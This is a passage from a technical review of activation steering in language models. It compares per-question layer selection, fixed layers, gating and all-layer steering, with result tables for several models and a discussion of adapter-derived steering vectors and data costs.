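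In another control, Nelwan and Wicaksono steered the model on each question using the best layers for a different question with the same right answer. The question's own layers did better by 1.8 to 9.8 points, which they take as evidence that the best layers depend on the input. But each question's own layers were chosen by an exhaustive search that included the borrowed layers, so the borrowed layers could not do better. The difference is more useful as an upper limit on what choosing layers can add once the right answer is known.

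### One layer or three

The same study also allows a comparison with one well-chosen layer. This table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, over all test questions. The fixed layers are those with the largest average effects when steered alone. They were chosen using the test answers, which gives them a slight advantage.

| Layers steered | Llama, fixed | Llama, ranker | Aya, fixed | Aya, ranker |
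|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 86.4 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
| 3 | 82.0 | 94.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |

Choosing a single layer separately for each question added 1.7 points on Llama and nothing on Aya. Most of the ranker's lead on Llama appears only with two or three layers. Beam search gained only 0.2 points more on Llama with five layers than with three.

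Part of the benefit of extra layers may come from stronger steering. Each additional layer receives its own vector at full strength, and the vectors of the middle layers point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 on Llama. Steering three layers therefore resembles steering one layer with a much larger vector, but Nelwan and Wicaksono did not test a single layer at two or three times the strength.

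The two-layer results in *Where to Steer* have the same problem. Steering at the two top predicted layers raised steerability by 16 percent in Llama and 25 percent in Qwen, but adding two vectors instead of one would tend to raise it anyway. With vectors from Learn to Steer, steering at a second layer roughly halved steerability on the multiple-choice questions.

Steering too strongly also does damage. Across 2,400 test cases, steering one fixed layer turned 12 right answers wrong, while steering five turned 249 right answers wrong and corrected only 228. With four fixed layers on Llama, full strength lowered the average probability of the right answer by 4.0 points, while half strength raised it by 10.1. Halving the strength also cut the average rise in the perplexity of the model's explanations from 143 to 3.

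To limit the damage, Nelwan and Wicaksono added a gate that sets the number of layers for each question. The gate adds layers in the ranker's order and measures the probability of the predicted answer after each one. It stops when another layer raises this probability by less than 0.1 percentage points, when the model no longer gives a clear "yes" or "no", or when it reaches a limit of three or five layers.

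The gate used 2.6 layers on average on Llama and 1.8 on Aya. Its average gain over all questions and both strength settings was 8.8 points, compared with 8.6 when always using three layers. Nearly all of its benefit to fluency came from one trait on Llama, the desire to create allies. For that trait, it reduced the average rise in perplexity from 45 to 20 but also reduced the gain from 15.9 points to 10.6.

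No selector, including exhaustive search, corrected 155 of the 206 test cases in which the model strongly favoured the wrong answer. Raising the probability of a one-word answer doesn't guarantee that the model's explanation will match it. When a judge model evaluated the explanations as well as the answers, the ranker was not significantly better than the fixed sets on Llama.

### Steering every layer

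Steering all layers at once removes the need to choose one, but it makes the total strength even more important. On Llama, Nelwan and Wicaksono found that steering all 32 layers at full strength lowered the probability of the right answer by 12 to 32 points, depending on the trait. When they divided the strength by $\sqrt{32}$, the probability rose by an average of 9.2 points, slightly more than the 7.8 from the best fixed layer at full strength. On Aya, steering all layers had almost no effect at either strength.

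One probable reason for the failure at full strength is that the vectors overlap. The average difference at a late layer includes what earlier layers added to the residual stream, so adding the vectors of all layers counts the same difference many times.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compute the vectors in a way that should reduce this overlap. They first train a LoRA adapter for a behaviour, then multiply its weight changes by a number $s$, where 0 means no adapter and 1 the full adapter. The steering vector at a layer is the rate at which the layer's output starts to change as $s$ rises from 0, averaged over $M$ examples:

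$$\mathbf{v}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_m, s)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=0}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_m$ is the state that enters the layer. Because the formula holds this state fixed, each vector represents the layer's own weight changes, and one adapter provides vectors for all layers.

They used these vectors to make three models write with elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language, alone and in combination. The table gives the percentage of outputs that showed a requested behaviour, averaged over the three behaviours:

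| Model | Steering one layer | Steering all layers | Using the adapters directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 |

Steering all layers helped on all three behaviours in Qwen. In Mistral, the drop came mainly from analogies, which fell from 16.6 to 0.3 percent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of layers, because the all-layer vectors came from adapters trained at all layers, while the single-layer vectors came from adapters trained for that layer. Kunda and colleagues also chose the single layer with an activation score, so an outcome sweep might have found a better one.

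Even when every layer receives a vector, a few may receive most of the change. If $p_l$ is layer $l$'s share of the total squared vector length, the effective number of layers is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_l p_l^2}$$

Equal vectors at ten layers and none elsewhere would give a value of 10. The averages were 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma. Steering all layers helped most in Qwen, where the change was most concentrated, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

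### The labelled trials behind a selector

The ranker needs 6,400 runs for every trait and model, from steering 200 labelled questions at each of 32 layers. *Where to Steer* also varies the strength. Its predictor for Llama-2-7B needs 76,800 steered runs per behaviour, from 400 training questions, 32 layers and six nonzero strengths. Collecting the data took 7 hours per behaviour on one GPU for Llama and 11 for Qwen, while training the predictor took less than a second.

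Gadgil and colleagues argue that their predictor requires no extra data, since they ran the same sweep to find the fixed layer. But choosing a fixed layer requires only averages, which take far fewer questions to estimate than a predictor takes to train. The full sweep in *Sweep Less, Steer More* took 5,500 steered runs, counting each question separately and including the runs that tuned the strength. The ranker's 6,400 runs would be enough to try all 32 layers at four strengths on 50 questions.

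Sharing a ranker between traits could reduce the number of trials. When Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a ranker on five traits and tested it on the sixth, it kept a median of 88 percent of its usual gain on Llama. Each new trait would still need its own steering vectors and, for the gate, a classifier trained on labelled answers. Nelwan and Wicaksono did not test whether a ranker transfers to other models or prompt formats.

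Once trained, the selectors take little time to run. The ranker and gate together added 76 milliseconds per prompt on Llama, so a 200-token response took about 2 percent longer than with LayerNavigator's fixed layers. The embedding model needed another 2.2 gigabytes of memory.
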